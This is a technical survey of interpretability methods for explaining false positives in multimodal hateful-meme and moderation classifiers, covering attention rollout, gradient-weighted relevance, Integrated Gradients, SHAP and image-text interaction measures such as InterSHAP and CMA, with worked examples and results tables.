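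Anyone visualising attention must also choose how to treat words that BERT splits into pieces. Clark and colleagues add up the attention to the pieces and average the attention from them, so that the attention from each word still adds up to 1. If the three pieces of "dishwasher" receive 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1, the word receives 0.2. A tool that displays the pieces separately would make the word look half as important or less.

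### Why raw weights mislead

Much of BERT's attention goes to the separator, a token that marks the end of a text. Clark and colleagues found that separators received more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. They also computed how strongly BERT's training error depended on each attention weight, and found that from layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to separators had very little effect on the error. They suggest that a head attends to the separator when its own function doesn't apply, so that the attention has no effect.

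Many visualisations leave out special tokens, which can mislead readers. Suppose a head gives 0.90 of its attention to the separator, 0.06 to one word and 0.04 to another. If the software removes the separator and rescales the rest, the words appear with 0.6 and 0.4, as if they had received all of the head's attention. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, warns against drawing conclusions from attention between words alone if the special tokens matter to the output. The software could at least print the share of attention it removed.

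The second problem is that a token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. The head multiplies the two, and value vectors differ in length. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2, twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. In 992 Wikipedia passages, separators had large weights but short vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69) and contributed little. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but their attention weights showed no such pattern. Within a head, vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around the average. The correction therefore matters most for separators, punctuation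 and very common words, and may make little difference between two rare words such as "dishwasher" and "sandwich". It also doesn't show the direction of the effect, since a long vector can push the score towards "harmless".

The third problem is that each layer mixes information from different tokens. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "sandwich" also contains information from the rest of the caption, so a high weight on that position in the last layer is a weight on the mixture. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that this mixing is heavy, and that the original word can usually still be recovered from the vector at its own position, but less often in later layers.

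### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to correct for mixing by tracing attention back through the layers to the input. Their method, attention rollout, first averages the heads of each layer into one matrix W. It then allows for the residual connection by averaging W with the identity matrix I, in which every token attends only to itself:

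A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Finally, it multiplies the matrices of all layers, from the last to the first:

R = A_L · A_(L−1) · … · A_1

The marker's row of R gives each input token's share. The multiplication computes this share by adding up the weights of all paths from the token to the marker, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it.

An example model has two layers and three tokens: the marker, "dishwasher" and "sandwich". The words come from a harmless meme that a classifier flagged in the study by Hee and colleagues, but the numbers are invented. In layer 1, "sandwich" attends mainly to "dishwasher", and the other two tokens attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the marker attends mainly to "sandwich".

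| | Marker | "dishwasher" | "sandwich" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: attention of "sandwich" | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The same, averaged with the identity | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Layer 2: attention of the marker | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The same, averaged with the identity | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Rollout for the marker | 0.6 | 0.235 | 0.165 |

In the raw map of layer 2, "sandwich" has the most weight, three times that of "dishwasher". Rollout reverses the order. The marker takes 0.3 from the "sandwich" position, but 45% of that came from "dishwasher". Rollout therefore gives "dishwasher" 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.235 and leaves "sandwich" with 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165.

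The reversal depends on assuming that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. If attention made up less than about 37% of each layer's output, "sandwich" would still rank higher. The real proportion depends on the lengths of the vectors, which rollout does not use.

Abnar and Zuidema tested the method on a small six-layer transformer. Given a sentence up to the verb, the model predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural. To measure each word's importance, they replaced the word with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. In the last layer, the average rank correlation with these scores was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. For raw attention, the correlation fell from 0.69 in the first layer to 0.10 in the second, as one would expect if mixing were the cause.

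Rollout's advantage over raw attention almost disappeared on a task closer to moderation, classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Abnar and Zuidema also compared the maps with input gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. Rollout's correlation with these gradients was 0.54 on the verb task. On the film reviews, with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, it was only 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention. The film-review test used only 100 sentences, but it gives little reason to expect rollout to rank the words of a flagged caption correctly.

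In most large vision-language models, a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so under rollout the first tokens accumulate weight simply because more positions can attend to them. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for this before using rollout on such a model.

### Gradient-weighted relevance

Neither raw attention nor rollout depends on the class being explained. Each produces the same map for "hateful" and "not hateful", so a highlighted word may have raised the score, lowered it or left it unchanged.

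Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, addressed this with gradients. Their first method also used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the chosen logit and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. A few months later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced that part with the attention weights themselves. For each layer, they multiply every weight by the gradient of the logit y with respect to it, set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

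Ā = mean over heads of max(0, (∂y/∂A) × A)

R ← R + Ā · R

R starts as the identity matrix, and the update runs from the first layer to the last. As with rollout, the marker's row gives the scores.

In the example, suppose the gradient of the "hateful" logit is 1 for the marker's link to "dishwasher" and −0.5 for its link to "sandwich" in layer 2. The products are 0.2 and −0.3, and the method sets the negative one to zero. If the gradients in layer 1 are close to zero, the final scores are 0.2 for "dishwasher" and 0 for "sandwich". Rollout would still give "sandwich" 0.165, even though more attention to it would have lowered the "hateful" logit. Setting negative products to zero hides evidence for "harmless", as the ReLU does in Grad-CAM. The developer can recover that evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients.

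Another advantage of using the gradient in multimodal classifiers is that the text map can reflect the image. In the ResNet-plus-BERT design, BERT never receives the image, so raw attention and rollout for the caption "love the way you smell today" are identical whether the picture shows a skunk or roses. If the classifier scores the two memes differently, neither map can help explain why. A gradient-weighted map can differ between the two memes because, as with Grad-CAM, the gradient passes through the fusion step.

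The calculation is simple for models like VisualBERT, which put words and image regions into one sequence. R then covers both, and the marker's row gives every word and every region a score. Other models, such as LXMERT, have layers in which the words attend to the image regions and the regions attend to the words. For these, Chefer and colleagues keep four matrices. R_tt and R_ii track relevance within the text and within the image, and start as identity matrices. R_ti and R_it track relevance between the two, and start at zero. When text tokens attend to image regions, the updates are:

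R_ti ← R_ti + (R̄_tt)ᵀ · Ā · R̄_ii

R_tt ← R_tt + Ā · R_it

The bar over R means the method has rescaled the accumulated relevance to balance it against each token's own identity. The first update accounts for words and regions having already mixed with their neighbours. The second adds relevance to words whose information reached the image regions earlier and now returns to the text. LXMERT's marker belongs to the text, so its row in R_tt contains the word scores and its row in R_ti contains the region scores.

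Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on 10,000 questions about images by removing tokens in order of their scores. LXMERT kept most of its accuracy even after they had removed more than 80% of the image regions, starting with the lowest-scoring. For words, the new method performed about as well as their earlier one, and both did much better than the older alternatives.

They also ran this kind of test on ImageNet photographs with a vision transformer. The figures are areas under the accuracy curve, in percent. If a map ranks the patches well, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-scoring patches are removed first and slowly when the lowest-scoring ones are removed first.

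| Method | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw last-layer attention | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Grad-CAM on the last attention layer | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance (2021) | 17.32 | 54.61 |

The gains over rollout are modest and averaged over many images. An earlier test by Chefer and colleagues used text, but it measured how well the marked words matched passages people had picked out in film reviews. Such agreement is evidence that an explanation is plausible, whereas the removal tests come closer to measuring whether it is faithful to the model.

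### The dispute over attention as explanation

The dispute began with BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text word by word in both directions and update a memory state at each word. Their single attention layer computes a weighted average of these states for the classifier.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested the first condition with a rank correlation, which is 0 for unrelated orders and 1 for identical ones. On film reviews, attention correlated with gradients at 0.37 and with the effect of leaving out each word at about 0.30. On posts about hockey and baseball, the correlation with gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. With a simple encoder that processes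 each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.

For the second test, they kept the trained model fixed and changed only its attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, and they found such weights for many texts. In one negative review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same.

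One exception was a model that detected diabetes in hospital notes. Changing its attention weights did change its positive predictions, probably because a few words were strong evidence of diabetes. An explicit slur may play a similar role in moderation. If so, attention would be more informative for posts with one such word than for posts whose meaning depends on the whole caption.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test, asking whether attention identifies the most important inputs to the attention layer itself, whatever those inputs contain. They set weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the predicted class changed. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in most cases neither removal changed the predicted class.

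They then removed items in order until the decision changed. If attention ranked the items well, a few removals should have been enough, but the recurrent models often needed a large share of all items removed. Ranking by gradient worked better in models with an encoder. In each of these models, the texts where the gradient order changed the decision sooner outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without an encoder, where each vector still stood for a single word, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Jain and Wallace also found that attention was less informative when an encoder mixed the words first.

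Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. A trained model computes its weights using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace had set the weights freely for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation without being the only one.

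They proposed four tests. The first replaced attention with equal weights. This barely reduced performance on two news datasets, from an F1 score of 0.964 to 0.960 on one, so those datasets can't show whether useful attention is explanatory. The second retrained the model from different random starting points to measure how much the weights normally vary. For one class in the diabetes data, they varied so much that the alternatives Jain and Wallace found looked less remarkable.

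In the third test, they trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while using different attention. This was harder than adjusting the attention for each text separately, but it often succeeded. On film reviews, the attention weights moved more than half the maximum possible distance, while the predictions changed by only 0.014 on average.

The fourth test applied the attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help this network too.

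| Source of the weights | Diabetes (F1) | Film reviews (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the imitating model | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most, so they contain information about which words are useful for the task. But someone investigating a false positive needs to know which words caused that particular flag, and a word can be useful across thousands of posts without having caused it. The imitating models also show that similar predictions can come with quite different maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter advise caution to anyone looking for one true, faithful explanation in the weights.

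Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought the debate had overlooked an easier solution, which was to use input attribution methods. Most users of attention maps are developers who want to know which input words mattered for a prediction, and input attribution methods are designed to answer that question. These methods follow the calculation from the input words to the output, while attention describes one point in between. Many also take little compute, needing only one forward and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova also note that training can hide a model's reliance on certain words by lowering their attention weights.

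Their argument is persuasive for explaining false positives, which involves the same goal and user they describe. They still consider attention useful for studying what individual heads do, and they cite one experiment in which attention trained for the purpose helped people finish a task faster.

### What carries over to transformers

The figures from Jain and Wallace and from Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests come from recurrent encoders or the simple models compared with them. Serrano and Smith also tested convolutional encoders, but not multi-head self-attention, which they said might behave differently. These papers' figures are therefore not estimates for BERT.

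The finding that a BiLSTM can classify news with equal attention weights clearly does not carry over to transformers. The BiLSTM's memory has already combined the words, whereas tokens in a transformer can exchange information only through attention, so the model depends on it much more. The concern about mixing still applies, because a transformer mixes tokens again in every layer, and Abnar and Zuidema's results suggest that this mixing affects raw attention.

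The objection that several sets of weights can give the same output also applies to transformers when the input is long enough. *On Identifiability in Transformers* proved that a head's weights are not unique when the input has more tokens than the head has dimensions (64 in BERT). Most meme captions are far shorter than that, but a long post can exceed the limit, as can the input to a model like VisualBERT when it combines 100 image regions with the caption. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a correction that makes the weights unique by removing the part that has no influence on the output, while keeping their sum at 1. The corrected weights still describe only one step of the model's calculation.

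Recent work tends to make weaker claims about what attention shows. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses rollout to study transformers that predict a single number. It treats terms such as "influence" and "information flow" as descriptions of the rollout matrices, not of how the model's internal vectors change. On this reading, the 0.235 for "dishwasher" describes the attention paths, and a developer would need other evidence to call the word a cause of the flag.

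Other researchers still use attention as an explanation, but test it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws that apply to a legal case, follows Wiegreffe and Pinter in treating attention over the sentences as a partial explanation. It tests this by removing the highest-weighted sentences and checking how the predictions change. This is a sensible test for captions too, provided the developer also removes randomly chosen words for comparison, because removing almost any word from a short caption may change the score.

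### Integrated Gradients and SHAP

Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the best-known attribution methods for text, both start by comparing the caption with a version that has its words missing.

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline b, such as a caption in which every token's vector is zero or stands for a blank. It moves from the baseline to the real input x in m small steps, averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in each token:

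IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂y/∂x_i, computed at b + (k/m)(x − b), for k = 1 to m

With enough steps, the token scores add up to the difference between the caption's logit and the baseline's. Averaging gradients along the path reduces the problem of saturated units, whose gradients can vanish at the real input.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses an idea from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. It measures how much the score rises when word i joins a set S of other words, and averages this over all the orders in which the n words could be added:

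φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (y(S with i) − y(S))

A caption of 14 words has 16,384 possible subsets of words, so software usually tests only a sample of them. The method needs only the model's scores, so it also works on a rented model whose API returns them.

A small example shows what the two methods add and what they miss. Suppose a classifier's score, y, depends on whether a caption contains "dishwasher" and "sandwich". Let d and s be 1 if the respective word is present and 0 if it is absent. In one version, y = min(1, d + s), so either word raises the score to 1 and the second adds nothing. In the other, y = d × s, so the score is 1 only if both words are present. Each table cell gives the score that either word receives when both are in the caption.

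| | Gradient at the input | Fall in score when the word is removed | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both words are needed | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When either word is enough, the plain gradient and the removal test give both words zero, although the two words together account for the whole score. Integrated Gradients and SHAP divide the credit correctly, but they give the same result when both words are needed. A developer who sees 0.5 and 0.5 can't tell whether deleting one word would clear the post. Bastings and Filippova argue more generally that a list of scores, one per word, explains a complex model only in a very narrow sense.

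The baseline also affects the result. Blanked-out words, and vectors halfway between a blank and a word, are unlike anything in the training data, and the model may respond to that difference. For a multimodal classifier, the developer also has to decide what to do with the image. Keeping it fixed shows how much each word contributes when paired with that image, which is usually what an investigation of the text needs.

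| | Raw attention, rollout | Gradient-weighted attention | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the chosen logit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can reflect the image when the branches are separate | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shows words that lower the score | No | Only with reversed gradients | Yes | Yes |
| Access needed | Attention weights | Attention weights and gradients | Token vectors and gradients | Scores |
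| Work per caption | One forward pass | One forward and one backward pass | m forward and backward passes | Many forward passes |

Integrated Gradients and SHAP can also disagree. *Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) found that SHAP concentrated its scores on a few explicit words, while Integrated Gradients spread them more widely. For a developer with access to the model, Integrated Gradients is a better default than attention for ranking the words of a flagged caption. Running it with two baselines takes little extra time, and if the top-ranked word changes, the ranking is too unstable to suggest a cause.

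## Finding out whether the image, the text or their combination caused the flag

Comparing a Grad-CAM map of the image with an attention map of the caption doesn't show whether the image or the caption caused the flag. Software scales each map to its own maximum, so the brightest image region and the darkest word look equally important even if one added much more to the logit. Removing the scaling doesn't help much, because Grad-CAM values and attention weights measure different things.

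The two maps also can't show interaction, the part of a score that arises only when a particular image and text appear together. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) point out that popular heatmap methods give credit to single parts of the input and leave out interactions between image and text. The skunk meme depends on such an interaction, since the picture and the sentence are each harmless alone.

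Developers need to know what caused the flag because the fix depends on it. If the caption alone triggers the flag, they can look for a word that the classifier weights too heavily. If only the combination triggers it, they need harmless training examples that pair the same words with similar pictures.

### Swapping or blanking one input

The easiest check is to rerun the classifier with the original caption and a different picture, then with the original picture and a different caption. If the score stays above the threshold without the original picture, the caption is probably enough to cause the flag. This takes two extra runs per post and requires no access to the model's internals.

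In *Perceptual Score*, Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) used swapping to measure how much a model relies on each input across a whole test set. They replaced each item's image or text with that of another item chosen at random, repeated this five times and recorded how far accuracy fell. They preferred swapping to deletion because trained models combine their inputs in ways that are hard to separate, and because swapping has no settings to tune. By this measure, more accurate visual question-answering models tended to rely less on the image than earlier ones.

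Change in accuracy is the wrong measure of how much the image contributed to a false positive. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, give the example of a model that relies on the image but misinterprets it. Its accuracy on that item is zero with the image and probably zero without it, so the image's measured importance is also zero. With only two classes, if replacing the image made the model clear the post, the image's measured importance would be negative. A developer should instead record the change in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of the flagged class. For a two-class model, the log-odds are the logit z if the model outputs one logit, or the difference between the logits if it outputs two.

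The choice of substitute can also distort the result. As with blanked-out words, the classifier may react to a black rectangle because it is unfamiliar. If the few posts without a picture in the training data were mostly violations, the classifier could also treat a blank image as evidence of a violation. A real picture from another post avoids this problem but creates a mismatched pair, and a classifier that is sensitive to mismatches may react to any swap. The swap can also create a new meaning, as when a random picture of a skunk turns a harmless compliment into an insult.

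*SHAPE* (2022) notes that random swaps can also mislead because some substitutes share the original's class and others don't, so their effects can cancel out in the average. In content moderation, a picture from a hateful post may raise the score and one from a harmless post may lower it, so the average may barely change even if the classifier relies heavily on pictures. A sensible version of the check uses 20 or more pictures from harmless posts on similar subjects and measures the spread of the scores as well as the average.

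### Separating the interaction

Swapping one input at a time cannot isolate the interaction. For that, the developer needs the classifier's score for four combinations: both original inputs, the original image with a substitute text, the original text with a substitute image, and both substitutes. In the language of game theory, image and text are two players, and v is the score when the players named in brackets are present:

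Φ_I = v(I) − v(∅)

Φ_T = v(T) − v(∅)

Φ_IT = v(I, T) − v(I) − v(T) + v(∅)

Φ_I is the contribution of the image alone, Φ_T that of the text alone, and Φ_IT that of their interaction. The three terms sum to the flagged post's score minus the score with neither original input.

The table shows this calculation for two hypothetical false positives. One is a meme, and the other is a marketplace listing for a toy gun that a classifier flagged as a weapon sale. All scores are log-odds of a violation.

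| | Meme | Toy-gun listing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither original input | −2 | −2 |
| Original image only | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Original text only | −1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Contribution of the image | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Contribution of the text | 1 | 3 |
| Interaction | 2.5 | −2.5 |

For the meme, the image contributes 0.5 to the log-odds, the text 1 and their interaction 2.5. Without the interaction, the log-odds would be −0.5, which is a probability of 38% instead of the classifier's 88%. An image map and a text map would not show the interaction, although it is the largest term, because it belongs to no single region or word.

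In the toy-gun listing, the photograph and the caption supply the same evidence, so the interaction is negative. Swapping one input at a time would mislead the developer. The log-odds are still 1.5 without the text and 1 without the image, so at a threshold of 50% the listing stays flagged both times and neither input seems to matter. Such overlap is probably common, since Levi and colleagues found that most risky videos showed signs of risk in more than one of text, picture and sound.

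Ordinary Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, split the interaction equally between the two inputs. The meme's image gets 1.75 and its text 2.25, while the listing's image gets 2.25 and its text 1.75. These values make the two posts look similar, even though the meme needs both inputs to cross the threshold and the listing needs only one.

The calculation should use log-odds because converting them to probabilities can create an interaction that the model doesn't have. Suppose the log-odds are −4 with neither input, −2 with either one alone and 0 with both, so the interaction is zero. As probabilities, these are about 2%, 12%, 12% and 50%, and the same formula gives an interaction of 28 percentage points. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026), a study of brain-tumour patients, avoids a similar distortion by using the network's raw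 risk score. It also uses average features as substitutes and checks them against shuffled features and zeros. The same check would suit a moderation model, since an interaction that appears with only one kind of substitute may be an artefact.

*Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (Hessel and Lee, 2020) extends the idea to whole test sets. Its method, EMAP, scores every text with every image. It uses these scores to compute the predictions of the closest additive model, which adds a fixed score for the image to a fixed score for the text. For a single post, the difference between the classifier's score and the additive score is the interaction term above, averaged over all the substitutes in the test set. If the additive predictions are as accurate as the classifier's, the interactions were not improving its accuracy.

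Hessel and Lee first tried EMAP on artificial data that a model could classify only by combining both inputs. A neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to guessing. On two datasets of questions about images, selected to require both inputs, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% and from 60.3% to 41.0%. They also tested seven tasks with ordinary social media posts, such as judging a tweet's sentiment. Removing the interactions with EMAP often made little or no difference on these tasks, even where the complex model had beaten a simple additive one. Beating an additive model is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to combine image and text.

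### MM-SHAP and InterSHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank's MM-SHAP computes a Shapley value for every text token and image patch, then adds up the absolute values separately for the text and the image. The text's share is its total divided by the sum of both totals. MM-SHAP leaves out a token by replacing it with a mask token, and a patch by setting its pixels to zero. It samples 2p + 1 subsets rather than testing all of them, where p is the combined number of tokens and patches.

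On matching photographs and captions, the text's share was 50% for CLIP, 36% for LXMERT and between 57% and 64% for four versions of ALBEF. On the same task, then, some models can rely more on the text and others more on the image. MM-SHAP is limited for explaining a false positive because it has no separate term for the interaction between image and text, and because its absolute values hide whether an input raised or lowered the score.

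Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, kept the interaction separate. For a single item with two inputs, their measure InterSHAP is:

InterSHAP = |Φ_IT| / (|Φ_I| + |Φ_T| + |Φ_IT|)

The hypothetical meme scores 2.5 / 4, or 62.5%. Wenderoth and colleagues apply the formula to class probabilities, so a developer has to supply log-odds instead to avoid the distortion described above.

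In a test on a function whose workings were known, InterSHAP measured 0% interaction over the dataset when one input held all the information and 99.7% when the answer required both inputs. Averaging the scores for single items gave slightly less accurate results, 1.8% and 96.9%, probably because errors from masking cancel out only over a whole dataset. These errors don't cancel out when investigating one flagged post, which is another reason to use several substitutes.

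A high interaction share doesn't show that a model's reasoning is sound. Wenderoth and colleagues trained a network on random data, where there was nothing to learn, and its interaction share was still 58%. On real medical data, the shares were much lower than in the hypothetical meme, at 0.4% to 1.9% for classifying cells and 1.2% to 12.3% for predictions from hospital records.

Interactions may have low shares partly because they are hard to learn. *InfMasking* (2026) includes a test in which a model must tell whether the texture of one image matches the colour of another under a fixed rule. Four of the six training methods it compares did no better than chance, and the best reached 77%. Many false positives are therefore likely to come mainly from one input, though memes that rely on a clash between picture and words may be an exception.

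If the interaction is large, the next step is to find out which words interact with which parts of the image. *MultiSHAP* (2025) applies the four-score formula to each pair of one word and one image patch, and averages the results over different subsets of the remaining words and patches. It could show, for example, that "dishwasher" raises the score mainly in combination with the region that contains a woman. A 14-word caption and a 49-patch grid make 686 pairs, so the method suits a few selected cases.

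Miyanishi and Nguyen (2024), in *Causal Intersectionality and Dual Form of Gradient Descent for Multimodal Analysis*, computed a gradient-based score for each attention weight in three hateful-meme models, then averaged the scores separately for links within the text, within the image and between the two. The scores did not differ significantly between the models before this split, but the separate averages showed that VisualBERT relied more than the others on links involving text. These scores are useful for comparing models, but they are weaker evidence about a particular flag than rerunning the model with a different input.

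### Counterfactual Modality Attribution

MM-SHAP and InterSHAP compare a post with masked or unrelated inputs. Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA) instead compares the post with an edited version that the classifier puts in a different class (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, *Which Modality Decides?*, August 2026).

CMA first searches for edits that change the classifier's prediction. Two diffusion models, which generate images or text by gradually undoing noise or masking, propose changes to the picture and the text. The classifier scores the candidates, and the search favours those that lower the probability of the original class. CMA accepts a candidate if the predicted class changes and stays changed after the image model has added noise to the edited picture and reconstructed it several times. It gives priority to accepted candidates that are closest to the original. The search uses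 only the classifier's scores, so it doesn't need gradients or attention weights.

CMA then scores the four combinations of original and edited inputs and calculates the image, text and interaction terms with the formulas above. The scores are the log-odds of the original class against all others. If the search accepts several edits, CMA averages the scores over them.

The three signed terms form the post's profile. CMA measures the distance from this profile to its 25th-nearest neighbour among the profiles of a reference population. A large distance means the classifier relied on its inputs in an unusual way. CMA selects the most unusual cases for review, and the reviewer also gets the edits that changed the prediction.

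Hasić and colleagues tested the method on classifiers built on Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Each input paired a picture of a handwritten digit with a text record containing a number. They trained one classifier to identify the digit in the picture and another to identify the number in the text, so they knew which input each classifier depended on.

For a second test, they planted shortcuts in the training data. In 2% of the digit pictures, a small marker in the corner indicated the class "0", and in another 2% of inputs, a line of text naming a site revealed the label. In a set of chest X-rays with reports, a hospital marker on the image indicated "abnormal" in 6% of cases. The test cases were inputs on which the classifier had followed the shortcut even though the other evidence pointed to a different label.

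The table shows how often each method ranked the right input first, over 100 inputs per classifier, and how well its profiles separated shortcut cases from clean ones. The separation score is the AUROC, the chance that a random shortcut case looks more unusual than a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Right input, image classifier | Right input, text classifier | Shortcut detection, digits | Shortcut detection, X-rays |
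|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 94.3% | 12.0% | 0.713 | 0.460 |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7% | 40.0% | 0.774 | 0.655 |
| MM-SHAP | 28.0% | 97.0% | 0.438 | 0.360 |
| EAGLE | 67.7% | 93.7% | 0.808 | 0.995 |
| MultiViz | 57.3% | 100% | 0.681 | 0.675 |
| InterSHAP | 100% | 100% | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| CMA | 100% | 100% | 0.987 | 1.000 |

Input×Gradient multiplies each input value by its gradient. For the text classifier, it identified the correct modality for only 12% of inputs and gave the image 77% of the credit on average. MM-SHAP favored the text, giving it more than half of the credit in both classifiers. A method that consistently favors one modality will look accurate on a classifier that relies on that modality, so a developer should test a method on at least one classifier of each kind before trusting it.

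Hasić and colleagues did not include Grad-CAM in the comparison. Like Input×Gradient, Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by values, but at a late layer and only for the image. The 12% figure therefore doesn't measure Grad-CAM's reliability, but it is a good reason to distrust summed gradient scores as a way to tell whether the image or the text caused a flag.

When CMA selected cases that ranked in the most unusual 10% relative to the reference population, it caught all the image shortcuts and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. At 20%, it caught 81.0% of the text shortcuts but also selected 4.4% of the clean digit inputs and 6.7% of the clean X-rays. These figures are based on very few cases, at most 15 per group for the digits and 10 for the X-rays, so a detection score of 1.000 doesn't rule out errors in a larger sample.

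InterSHAP detected the shortcuts almost as well as CMA, so CMA's main advantage is showing where they were. Hasić and colleagues measured location accuracy as the area shared by the edit and the planted marker, divided by the total area they cover. CMA scored 0.97 on the digits and 0.84 on the X-rays. The best of the other methods scored 0.56 and 0.15, Input×Gradient scored 0 on both, and InterSHAP gives no location. In one example, the classifier read a 7 as a 0 because of the marker, and removing the marker corrected the prediction.

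CMA takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one GPU, so 1,000 false positives would take between 12 and 20 hours. InterSHAP needs only a few classifier runs per substitute, so a team could run it on every error and use CMA only for the cases that remain unexplained.

The planted shortcuts were easy to recognise as unusual because they were rare, but real shortcuts may be common. If a classifier flags most memes that combine a woman with a kitchen word, that pattern is part of its usual behaviour, and comparing profiles won't pick it out. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that a good decision can have an unusual profile.

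The preference for small edits creates another difficulty for memes. Suppose the search clears the skunk meme by changing only the picture. The text is unchanged, so the text and interaction terms are both zero by construction, and the method attributes the flag entirely to the image. If the search had changed only the sentence, the method would have attributed the flag entirely to the text. A developer should check which inputs an edit changed before interpreting a small interaction term. The text model also replaces whole lines or sentences, which would often mean a meme's entire caption.

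CMA can also run on some commercial models through an API. Hasić and colleagues applied it this way to Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, a vision-language model, using 47 dermatology cases with multiple-choice answers. The text's average share rose from 30% for the shortest case descriptions to 53% for the longest, and the interaction's share was between 28% and 38%. Nobody knows the true shares for this model, so the test couldn't establish whether these attributions were correct.

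### Text and image in hateful-meme models

Studies of hateful-meme classifiers disagree about which input matters more. Aggarwal and colleagues concluded in 2024 that almost all of what a classifier can transfer to a new kind of meme comes from the text. They trained three multimodal classifiers on each of three datasets, which were Hateful Memes, memes about COVID-19 and US elections, and misogynistic memes. Each classifier did much worse on the datasets it wasn't trained on. For example, VisualBERT trained on the misogynistic memes had an F1 score of 0.85 on that dataset, 0.51 on Hateful Memes and 0.39 on the COVID-19 and election memes.

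They then trained a text-only BERT on nine hate speech datasets that contained no memes. The table compares BERT with the better of each multimodal model's results on datasets that model was not trained on.

| Model | COVID-19 and elections | Misogyny | Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| UNITER | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa with ResNet | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
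| BERT, text only | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The text-only model did about as well as the multimodal ones. Aggarwal and colleagues also applied the MM-SHAP calculation to their simplest multimodal model, which combines RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with a ResNet. The text's average share was 83%, but it fell to 52% when they added automatically generated descriptions of the pictures to the training text. On their own confounders, this model's F1 score was on average 0.18 higher when the text had changed than when the image had.

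Hee and colleagues, by contrast, summed gradients in VisualBERT and ViLBERT and found that the image contributed more. They suggest this may be because the models receive 100 image regions but only about 14 words per meme. Both results can be correct, because a gradient measures sensitivity to a small change, while a Shapley value measures the effect of removing a part. The two results also came from different models. Strong reliance on the image is also compatible with poor transfer, because a classifier can rely heavily on the images in its own dataset even if what it learned from them is useless on other datasets.

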